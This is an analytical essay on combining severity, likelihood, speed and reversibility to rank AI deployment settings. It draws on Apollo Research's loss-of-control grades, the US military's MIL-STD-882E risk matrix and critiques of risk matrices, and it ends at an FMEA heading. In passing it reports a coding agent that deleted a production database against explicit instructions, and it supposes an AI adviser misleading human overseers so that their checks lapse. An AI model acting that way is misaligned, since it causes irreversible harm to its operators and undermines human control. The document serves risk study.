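# Combining severity, likelihood and speed into one ranking of AI settings

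## What is being ranked, and four settings to test the methods on

Governments and companies run AI systems in stock exchanges, benefits offices, power grids and air-defence batteries. Any of these systems may act in ways its operators did not intend, and the consequences would differ greatly depending on where it runs. A risk ranking of AI settings orders them by how much a failure in each would matter. A setting is a use of AI together with the place where it runs and the powers it has there. The same language model is in a different setting when it drafts letters for a bank than when it moves the bank's money.

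People draw up such rankings because they cannot examine everything at once. A regulator has to choose which uses to allow, which to test before they start and which to watch most closely afterwards. The European Commission, for example, may add uses to the list of high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, observes that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to prioritise AI risks among the main challenges for policymakers, and notes that researchers still know little about how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of new risks.

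In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) take their definition of risk from an international safety standard, which defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The standard's definition leaves open how to combine the two, which is part of what makes ranking difficult. Multiplying them is the usual method, but one could also add scores or refuse everything above a limit. The choice gets harder when speed and permanence also count.

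### The criteria

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the much narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that a system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That definition would exclude a trading program that loses money for ten minutes until somebody unplugs it. The wider definition is more useful for a ranking, because a ranking limited to catastrophes would be little help to someone deciding about AI in a benefits office.

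**Severity** is how much harm a failure does if it happens. Comparing lost money with lost lives requires choosing an exchange rate. In the worked examples, one harm unit stands for one death or 10 million dollars lost. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed used a five-step scale on which "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. Taken literally, that equates one death with 100,000 dollars, a hundredth of the rate in the harm unit, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors at each level might not be equivalent. Changing the rate changes the severity of settings where failures mainly lose money relative to settings where they mainly kill people.

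**Likelihood** is the probability of a failure over a given period, which is one year unless stated otherwise. The period matters when comparing estimates. The same experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practices continue. If the risk is constant, 10 percent over five years is about 2 percent a year, so comparing the five-year figure directly with an annual one would overstate the risk almost fivefold.

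**Speed of onset** is how quickly the harm builds up once the failure begins, and **detectability** is how easily people notice that it has begun. Together they determine the intervention window, which is the time between the first detectable sign of failure and the point when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. Suppose a harm takes three years to build up. If an auditor notices in the first month, the window is almost three years. If nobody notices until month thirty, the window is only six months, and five-sixths of the harm has already happened if it builds at an even pace. Gruetzemacher points out that some losses of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles, and recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, like the trading halts on US stock markets.

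**Reversibility** is the share of the harm that people can later undo or make good. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for the actions of AI agents, counts an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the prior state. A user can discard a draft, for example, but can't recover a file from a store that keeps no earlier versions. This test gives a yes-or-no answer, but the harm from a whole setting is usually only partly reversible. A court can order an office to repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but the claimant may have lost a home in the meantime. The EU AI Act is stricter, and in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

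### Scales, and rules for combining them

Whether two criteria can sensibly be multiplied depends on what their numbers mean. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves that order. His example is mineral hardness. The severity grades from 1 to 5 in many risk assessments are usually ordinal too, since a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not. A ratio scale, such as time in minutes, has a true zero, so multiplying and dividing make sense, and six minutes is twice as long as three. The only change it allows is multiplying every value by a constant, as when minutes are converted to seconds.

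Multiplying ordinal scores can produce a ranking that depends on the numbers chosen for the grades. Hazard X has likelihood 2 and severity 5, while hazard Y has likelihood 4 and severity 3, all on five-step ordinal scales. The products are 10 and 12, so Y ranks first. If the highest severity grade is relabelled as 9 instead of 5, the grades stay in the same order and the hazards are unchanged, but X now scores 18 and ranks above Y, which still scores 12. This is a rank reversal, meaning that a method places the smaller risk above the larger one or swaps two items for a reason unrelated to them. With ratio scales, changing the unit multiplies both products by the same number, so their order stays the same.

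Stevens would allow arithmetic on ordinal data, since it had led to fruitful results in many cases, but he warned that averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The steps on AI risk scales can be very unequal. In the expert survey, "substantial" physical harm ends at 99 casualties, and the next level, "severe", runs up to a million deaths. An average can also hide differences between risks. In the same survey, dangerous AI capabilities and competitive racing between developers both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for the capabilities and 16.6 percent for the racing. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference may be noise, but the mean severity would not show it even if it were real.

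The other choice concerns the rule. Under a compensatory rule, a low score on one criterion can be offset by a high score on another, as when a student fails chemistry but passes the year on the average mark. Under a screening rule, an item drops out for failing one criterion whatever its other scores, as when the student must pass every paper. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British officials, gives the standard compensatory form:

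V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + (v₃ × w₃) + …

Each v is an option's score on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. According to the handbook, a practical warning sign that this condition may not hold is that people answer "it depends" when asked for a preference.

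Risk criteria fail this test. How much warning time is worth giving up for a more reversible outcome depends on how likely a failure is, and if failure is impossible, neither warning time nor reversibility matters. In a weighted sum, a severe outcome still adds to the score even when it has no chance of occurring. A product works better because it is zero when either factor is zero. Expected harm, the sum over outcomes of probability times severity, is a compensatory rule that multiplies factors in this way.

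Screening requires people to state only where the limit lies, not how many dollars equal a life. But it doesn't rank the items that pass, and it treats an item just inside the limit quite differently from one just outside it. In practice the two kinds of rule often appear together. Government Analysis Function guidance allows analysts to set an absolute minimum on each criterion and remove options that miss it before they score the rest. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

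### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their testers, has already published a grading made for this subject in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

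They graded these scenarios on two measures. Severity covers how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen pieces up again. Persistence is therefore different from irreversibility. After a missile hits an airliner, the harm can't be undone, but there is nothing left to interrupt.

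The result is three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

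The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control lies at about 1.4 billion dollars. Stix and colleagues took the 1 billion dollar threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the Bounded degree and four into the Strict one. Since none fell below the line, Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not properly cover smaller events. That seems a weak basis for a definition, because the scenarios come from a literature mostly about disasters, whose writers were unlikely to work out a minor failure at a benefits office in detail.

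The two measures are also not independent, because Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both axes. They argue that harms which are harder to interrupt last longer and cost more, and they consider the two measures roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. Using one estimate puts every scenario on the diagonal of their chart, so the grading in effect has only one dimension, which is money.

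They also name deployment contexts that deserve particular caution, such as critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and if features such as complexity or a short time to respond make the malfunction more likely to cascade. The institution alone does not determine whether a context is high-stakes. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army is not in a high-stakes context, while one in active use for targeting is.

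The *Playbook* by Stix and colleagues does not rank infrastructure, the military and AI research against one another, and it does not estimate how likely any scenario is. It notes that a malfunction in a high-stakes context is more serious but not necessarily more probable. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) later divided the contexts more finely, into five: safety-relevant research at leading AI laboratories, the security of those laboratories, military decision support, autonomous weapons and critical infrastructure. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues ranks 14 economic sectors by vulnerability, with information, national security and finance near the top. That ranking averages over 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons, so it is poor evidence about loss of control.

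Stix and colleagues do use a screening rule for some deployments, such as direct AI control of nuclear weapons, which they hold should be rejected whatever the benefits and safeguards.

### The four test settings

Applying different methods to the four settings in the table shows how the order changes with the method. All the figures are invented and describe no real system.

| Setting | Failures a year | Time for the harm to build | Severity (harm units) | Reversible share | Lasting harm (harm units) |
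|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 1 | minutes | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 0.2 | three years, evenly | 400 | 25% | 300 |
| C. Air-defence system that fires by itself | 0.1 | seconds | 150 | 0% | 150 |
| D. AI advice in nuclear early warning | 0.000001 | minutes | 100 million | 0% | 100 million |

The trading agent in setting A goes wrong about once a year and within minutes loses the equivalent of 500 million dollars, nine-tenths of which is recovered. In B, a scoring system starts making wrong decisions about claimants once every five years on average. If nobody intervenes, the harm grows by about 133 units a year until it reaches 400. An auditor who stopped the system after twelve months would prevent two-thirds of the harm. In C, a battery fires at the wrong target about once every ten years and kills roughly as many people as a full airliner carries. In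 D, a false warning leads to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people.

The system in D only gives advice, but the reasoning in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* suggests that it could still lead to a loss of control. A human overseer misled by an AI system may no longer carry out the checks that keep the system, or the weapons, under control. D would pass the screen that Stix and colleagues propose, at least as they word it, because an adviser does not directly control anything.

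The second column gives frequencies, which for rare events are almost the same as probabilities. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, 0.1 a year means a 9.5 percent chance of at least one failure in a given year, and 0.2 a year means 18 percent. The difference is larger for A, where an average of one failure a year means a 63 percent chance of at least one, since some years have two or three and others have none.

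The table has no column for detectability, because it is hard to estimate plausibly without knowing who is watching, but the differences are fairly clear. A trading loss appears in the accounts within minutes. A wrongly refused benefit looks like any other refusal until someone appeals, which probably makes B the hardest failure to notice. In C the mistake becomes obvious only when it is too late, and in D the danger is that a false warning looks like a true one.

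Apollo Research's grading only partly sorts the four settings. At $10 million per harm unit, A costs $500 million and counts as a Deviation, while B costs $4 billion and exceeds the threshold for Bounded loss of control. C costs $1.5 billion, just above that threshold, but would fall below it at $9 million per death, so its degree depends on the dollar value placed on a life. C also scores differently on the two measures, since its harm is severe but a crew could switch the battery off after the first shot.

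Stix and colleagues convert dollars into a score with a logarithmic formula that gives 100 points to a loss of 550 trillion dollars, their figure for human extinction, the worst scenario they plotted. A scores 59 on this scale, C 62, B 65 and D 102, so a war that leaves almost 99 percent of humanity alive ranks above extinction. The exchange rate is again the cause. 550 trillion dollars spread over about 8 billion people is roughly 70,000 dollars a life, compared with 10 million in the harm unit. By the verbal definitions, D would belong in the Bounded degree unless the war permanently destroyed humanity's prospects. The severity scale in the expert survey is no finer for the other three settings, since it puts A (by its cost in money), B and C all in the level called "severe".

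The Government Analysis Function handbook recommends checking for dominance before assigning weights. One setting dominates another if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one. A setting that dominated all the others would rank first, and no further method would be needed. No setting here dominates any other, because in each of the six possible pairs, the setting that fails more often is less bad on some other criterion. A fails most often, C does its harm fastest, D is by far the most severe, and C and D tie as the hardest to reverse. A single ranking therefore requires deciding how much severity outweighs how much likelihood, and how much to value an hour of warning or the ability to repair a loss.

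A careless choice of ranking method distorts setting B's position the most. B does not have the worst figure for frequency, speed, severity or irreversibility, so a rule based only on the worst figure in each column would miss it. But it is second in both frequency and severity, and multiplying the two places it well above the air-defence system.

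## The US military's risk matrix

Since 1969, the US Department of Defense has had a common standard for judging the dangers of its equipment. Engineers usually refer to the current edition, *System Safety* (2012), by its number, MIL-STD-882E. It covers aircraft, weapons, buildings and software, from design to disposal. It uses a look-up table instead of arithmetic to combine severity and likelihood. An engineer grades a hazard on both, finds the cell where the two grades meet and reads off one of four risk levels.

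The 2012 text is still in force, with one amendment. The department issued Change 1 in September 2023, mainly to bring in harm to civilians. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the revisions, none of which changes the tables. A working group had also looked for an outside standard to replace the text. It identified 31, found only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because that standard had no mandatory risk matrix. By October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*), and a new edition, 882F, was to follow if the department approved one. 882F does not appear to have come out. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the latest version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred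 to MIL-STD-882E in a supplement dated 1 May 2026.

### The tables

The Department of Defense standard has four severity categories:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
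| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Any one outcome in a row is enough to put a hazard in that row's category. The Catastrophic category starts at one death or $10 million in losses, which is exactly one harm unit, and has no upper limit, so it includes both a fatal fall from a ladder and a nuclear war. Reversibility counts only for environmental damage. Monetary loss is defined as the total cost of repairs, clean-up, injuries and fines, with no deduction for money recovered later.

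The matrix combines these categories with five levels of probability:

| Probability (example figures) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to under 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to under 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
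| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning signs can move a hazard to this level.

The figures come from an appendix and are only examples. A programme has to document the numbers it uses and choose what they measure, such as mishaps per year of service, per flight hour, per missile fired or over the life of one item. The choice matters because the verbal descriptions don't fit the figures over every period. For example, a Probable mishap "will occur several times in the life of an item", so a probability below 10 percent fits only if it refers to a period much shorter than the item's life.

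The rows for Frequent and Probable are identical, so a mishap that happens every year gets the same risk level as an equally severe one that happens every fifty years. The department must formally accept every known risk before exposing people to it, and a representative of the users must also agree if the risk is High or Serious. The matrix is a compensatory rule and has no cutoff, so the department can accept even a High risk.

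### The test settings in the matrix

All four test settings are Catastrophic, because even the mildest, the trading agent in A, causes 50 harm units. Deducting the money the owners recover would not change A's category, because the permanent loss would still be 50 million dollars. The owners would have to recover more than 98 percent of the loss to bring A down a category.

A fails once a year, B every five years and C every ten, so all three are Frequent and their level is High. D, at one in a million a year, is Remote, and its level is Serious. C and D both lie exactly on a boundary between likelihood categories. This doesn't matter for C, because a Probable catastrophe is also High. But if the estimate for D were 0.9 in a million, D would be Improbable and its level only Medium. Nobody can estimate the frequency of nuclear war that precisely.

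Expected harm gives a very different order. On average, D causes 100 harm units a year, B 80, A 50 and C 15. The matrix ranks none of the six possible pairs correctly, because it ties A, B and C and places D below all three. Someone who distrusts the figures for D can leave it out, but the matrix still ties the other three.

Programmes may ask for approval to use other limits, and higher limits would separate the settings better. Suppose Catastrophic started at 10,000 harm units, Critical at 100 and Marginal at 1. B and C would then be Critical in severity and High in risk. A, the trading agent, would be Marginal and D, the nuclear early-warning system, would be Catastrophic, but both would rank as Serious risks. A would lose its place at the top only because the limits had changed.

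It is also doubtful whether A and B belong in the matrix. The standard covers death, injury, illness, environmental damage, and damage to or loss of equipment or property. A trading loss or a wrongly refused benefit is perhaps a loss of property, but the definition of monetary loss mostly concerns the cost of repairing and replacing things. The standard was written for military equipment, so applying its matrix to a stock exchange or a benefits office is an analogy. This matters to anyone who wants to use the matrix for AI in general.

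### Software, and the time to intervene

Neither table has a place for speed. It enters through a separate procedure for software, which leaves out probability altogether. The reason that the Department of Defense gives is that the probability of failure of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data, since software is generally specific to one application. The procedure uses the degree of control that the software has instead. There are five software control categories, and each combines with severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

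| Software control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
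| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

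The index determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. A programme that skips the work at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and its manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Skipping the work at indices 2, 3 and 4 gives risk levels of Serious, Medium and Low.

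The difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous software is whether anyone has time to step in, which is close to the idea of an intervention window. The benefits system in B is semi-autonomous if the office has planned an independent audit. If nobody is checking, it is autonomous, even though the harm builds up slowly. The trading agent in A is semi-autonomous only if an automatic limit can cut it off within minutes. The air-defence system in C is autonomous because it fires within seconds.

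Yet these distinctions have no effect on the result. The index for autonomous and semi-autonomous software differs in only one column, Critical, which covers losses from 1 to 10 million dollars. For anything worse the index is 1 in both categories. A, B and C therefore all get index 1, whether or not they leave time to intervene. (This again treats A and B by analogy. Neither controls any hardware, so a literal reader could put both in category 5 and check nothing.)

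Setting D is different because its system only gives advice, so its category depends on how quickly officers must act on that advice and what else they can consult. If they must carry out a fixed procedure immediately, and an error or delay in the display would allow the disaster to happen, the system counts as semi-autonomous and gets index 1. If they have time to compare the warning with radars and satellites that do not rely on the AI system, it counts as redundant fault tolerant and gets index 2. Of these two indices, only index 1 requires analysis of the code, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

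A programme manager might even argue for the Influential category and index 3, on the ground that doing nothing would avoid a war. The definitions seem to rule this out, because that category covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. But the table still gives an index for Influential software with Catastrophic outcomes, so the standard is inconsistent.

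D ranks higher when probability is left out. It comes last in the risk matrix, but in the software table it is level with the others or one step behind. But the index indicates how much work a programme must do before it can judge the risk, and the standard warns against reading it as a measure of the risk itself.

An optional appendix bases that later judgement on how many safeguards remain if the software goes wrong. The risk is High if a defect can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap or if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three do. An early-warning system backed by a radar check and a human decision would be Medium. The count overstates the protection if the safeguards aren't independent, as when the AI system has already misled the officer making the decision.

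### How a matrix misranks hazards

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of such tables and named an earlier edition of the US standard among those that had made them popular. Four invented hazards, graded with the tables of MIL-STD-882E, illustrate his main results:

| Hazard | Loss per mishap | Mishaps a year | Severity and probability | Level | Expected loss a year |
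|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10 million | 0.001 | Catastrophic, Occasional | High | $10,000 |
| Q | $900,000 | 0.05 | Marginal, Probable | Serious | $45,000 |
| R | $90,000 | 1 | Negligible, Frequent | Medium | $90,000 |
| S | $50 million | 0.5 | Catastrophic, Frequent | High | $25 million |

The matrix rates both P and S as High, although S's expected annual loss is 2,500 times as large. Cox calls this range compression. The matrix also ranks P above Q, even though Q's expected loss is more than four times as large, which is a rank reversal. Of the six pairs, the matrix orders only two correctly (S above Q and S above R), ties one and gets three wrong. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10 percent.

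The three mistakes all occur among P, Q and R, where the severe hazards are rare and the mild ones frequent. The matrix ranks these hazards in exactly the opposite order to their expected losses. This is worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each pair would get half of them right on average. Cox shows that this can happen when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. His result doesn't mean that matrices always fail this way, but such a correlation is probably common in practice, since engineers work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. The test settings follow the same pattern, with frequent and fairly mild failures in A and an extremely rare and severe one in D.

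Cox also found that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, because nobody can grade severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose a machine fails 0.05 times a year on average. One failure in a hundred kills somebody, and the others each do $50,000 of damage. An analyst who grades the fatal failures separately will classify them as Catastrophic but Remote, which gives a rating of Serious. Another, who grades the typical failure, will rate the risk Medium. A third may combine the worst outcome with the frequency of all failures and rate the risk High. AI systems that operate in open surroundings will often have a similar range of outcomes. The air-defence system in C, for example, could hit a small drone or a full airliner.

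Many organisations attach numbers to the cells. The codes in the US standard are only labels, but a US Army matrix reproduced by Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, has numerical scores. It grades likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4. The numbers in the cells are a weighted sum of the two grades, with a weight of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence, although Wall describes the score as a product. An almost certain, serious event scores 3.8 and a highly likely, catastrophic one scores 4.0. Exchanging the weights would give 4.2 and 4.0, reversing the order. Wall found no explanation for the weights.

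Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) made a similar criticism in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* after reviewing 30 papers from the oil and gas industry. Some of these papers gave the worst grade the highest number and others gave it the lowest, and this choice alone can change which risk ranks first when someone multiplies the grades. They concluded that the arbitrariness is inherent in the structure of risk matrices and that better design cannot remove it. A matrix without scores, like the one in MIL-STD-882E, avoids this problem, but somebody still had to decide that a Remote catastrophe is Serious rather than High, and the standard gives no derivation for that decision either.

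### Readers, and the case for the matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, that tested how well people understand risk matrices. The experiments compared matrices of various designs with plain text. The matrices were not always better than text at conveying the information. When the steps on the scales were unequal, people understood the matrix better if its labels showed this. There was weaker evidence that enlarging the cells to match the steps also helped. None of the design changes affected participants' preference for reducing a risk's impact rather than its likelihood.

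These results matter for the US standard because its probability levels are very unequal in width. Most span a factor of ten, but Remote spans a factor of a thousand, and the names of the levels don't show this. Wall cites research finding that people treat probabilities of up to about 5 percent as zero. If so, an expert who grades by feeling will find it hard to tell Occasional, Remote and Improbable apart, and for a Catastrophic hazard these levels give different risk ratings of High, Serious and Medium.

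Matrices are usually defended on grounds other than the ranking they produce. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis by two serving US officers, repeat the argument that a matrix prompts a thorough discussion, which can be more valuable than the rating itself. A matrix also helps make priorities more consistent and shows complicated information in a single picture. The risk managers they interviewed across the department agreed from experience, and some added that everyone understands the format and that it helps senior officials find the biggest risks quickly.

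This is fair evidence that matrices are useful in meetings, but weaker evidence that they improve decisions. The people interviewed were judging a tool they are required to use, and Cox found little research that tested whether matrices improve risk management. The discussion is also only useful if the participants have stated the risk clearly and defined the grades well, and interviews in the same thesis suggest that they often don't for new technology. Gregorian and Yoo report that managers would have to make up the estimates for a programme that has experimental components with no reliability data.

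Wall would prefer experts to help build quantitative models. In his example of earthquake damage, geologists estimate the frequency and size of earthquakes, engineers estimate the damage, and a simulation produces the distribution of costs. This approach is sound for a hazard with a long record. The trading agent in A might have such a record after a few years of operation, but there are no data on nuclear wars that began with AI advice, so a model of D would still depend on guesses, although it would make them explicit.

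### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

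An earlier edition of the standard applied at the time, so this grading applies the present tables in hindsight. Each shootdown killed somebody, so the severity is Catastrophic. Probability depends on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so two shootdowns is a rate of about 5 in 100,000 sorties, which is Remote and makes the risk level Serious. Counted per campaign, the same two events are Frequent and the level is High. The Department of Defense standard allows either denominator, provided that the programme documents its choice.

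This would matter even more for AI, because a flaw in a model is present in every battery that runs the same software. Each aircraft in view of any of those batteries is another chance for a rare mistake to occur, so the rate per aircraft can seem acceptable even when the rate for the whole force is not. Anyone who compares AI settings with this matrix should therefore use the same denominator for all of them, as the table of test settings does by counting failures per year.

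The software categories work better, but only if the analyst considers more than whether a human was involved. A Patriot crew had to approve the launch against the Tornado, which suggests category 3, where someone else completes the command. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards that can respond in the time available. The board thought the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the crew had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust. The software was therefore closer to category 2, since it displayed information that required immediate action. Its index would be 1 instead of 2, and the programme would have to analyse the code that classified the target.

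### Deliberate strikes on the wrong target

The standard may not cover the Patriot shootdowns. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional death", injury, illness or damage. The crews fired on purpose, but they didn't mean to kill allied pilots. The shootdowns were therefore mishaps if "unintentional" refers to the deaths, but not if it refers to the firing.

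The wording supports both readings. "Unintentional" modifies "death", which favours counting every killing of someone whom nobody meant to kill. But the definition of a hazard describes a mishap as an "unplanned event", and a strike that officers have planned and ordered hardly fits that description. The definition of a mishap also has a clause that adds environmental damage from planned events, and this clause would be unnecessary if planned events already counted.

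A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Press reports that cite US officials, including *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* in Newsweek (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven targeting system US forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so AI's role is still in dispute.

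If those reports are right, somebody chose the building deliberately, mistaking it for a military target. On the wider reading, this was a Catastrophic mishap, the same category as a single death. On the narrower one, it was not a mishap, and a safety engineer would have no reason to enter wrong target identification in the matrix, however often it happened. A ranking of AI settings needs the wider reading, because the narrower one excludes deaths from deliberate strikes on wrongly identified targets and would make a targeting system appear safer than a forklift truck.

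Change 1 partly closes the gap. It defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations during hostilities, with no condition about intent. A strike on a wrongly identified school would clearly count. Hales says the purpose is to build features into future weapons that protect civilians, such as a way to abort after launch, and the amended text lists mitigating civilian harm among the requirements that a programme may have to identify. But Hales mentions no change to the definition of a mishap or to the severity categories, which the matrix uses. Civilian harm from a deliberate strike can therefore lead to a design requirement without getting a risk level.

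### Current guidance on AI

The Pentagon applies the same standard to AI as to other equipment. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, its engineering rules require a programme's lead systems engineer to use MIL-STD-882E for safety risks. DeLuca and Vega also link the standard to the system safety that the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires. *System Safety Engineering*, a web page of the department's engineering office, describes further development of system safety as imperative because of autonomous systems, AI and increasingly complex software.

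The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice. It covers autonomous military systems that act physically and excludes business systems and decision aids that do not. It would therefore cover only C of the four test settings. It would exclude the nuclear early-warning adviser in D, which could do by far the most harm.

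The guidebook describes safety as proving that hazards do not exist, which is harder without a human operator to catch mistakes. Responsibility shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers, and nobody knows how opaque AI components will behave in untested situations. Analysing the code, as index 1 requires, is also likely to reveal less about a neural network than about ordinary software, because most of a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training.

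One method the guidebook recommends is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to avoid, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise. In C, analysts would find that a cease-fire order is useless if it arrives after the missile has left, even when every component works perfectly.

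The Department of Defense guidebook reports one case in which a team used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety processes but before the aircraft flew. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is a single case, but it suggests that the mandatory processes can miss many safety issues in an AI system. However, STPA does not produce probabilities or severities, so it cannot rank settings on its own.

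The guidebook separately suggests that testers count major failures, incorrect decisions and losses of control over time, and fit a curve to predict future performance. This could supply the frequencies the matrix needs, at least for failures common enough to appear in tests. Most such models do not account for changes in the environment, which is a serious limitation for a weapon that moves from a test range to a war.

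Gregorian and Yoo propose combining STPA with the matrix. They keep the severity categories but replace probability with a grade for how well the safeguards work. Removing a danger through the design counts most, detecting it in time to respond counts less, and training and procedures count least. Their thesis supervisor, Nancy Leveson, developed the theory behind STPA. They tried the idea only on a hypothetical helicopter. Under their proposal, the rarity of nuclear war would no longer lower the level of the system in test setting D, and if its main safeguard were the training of the officers who read its warnings, it would rank near the top.

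## Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts of a product or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. They score each possible failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and traces it to a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals began using it in the 1990s.

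### From a flowchart to a number

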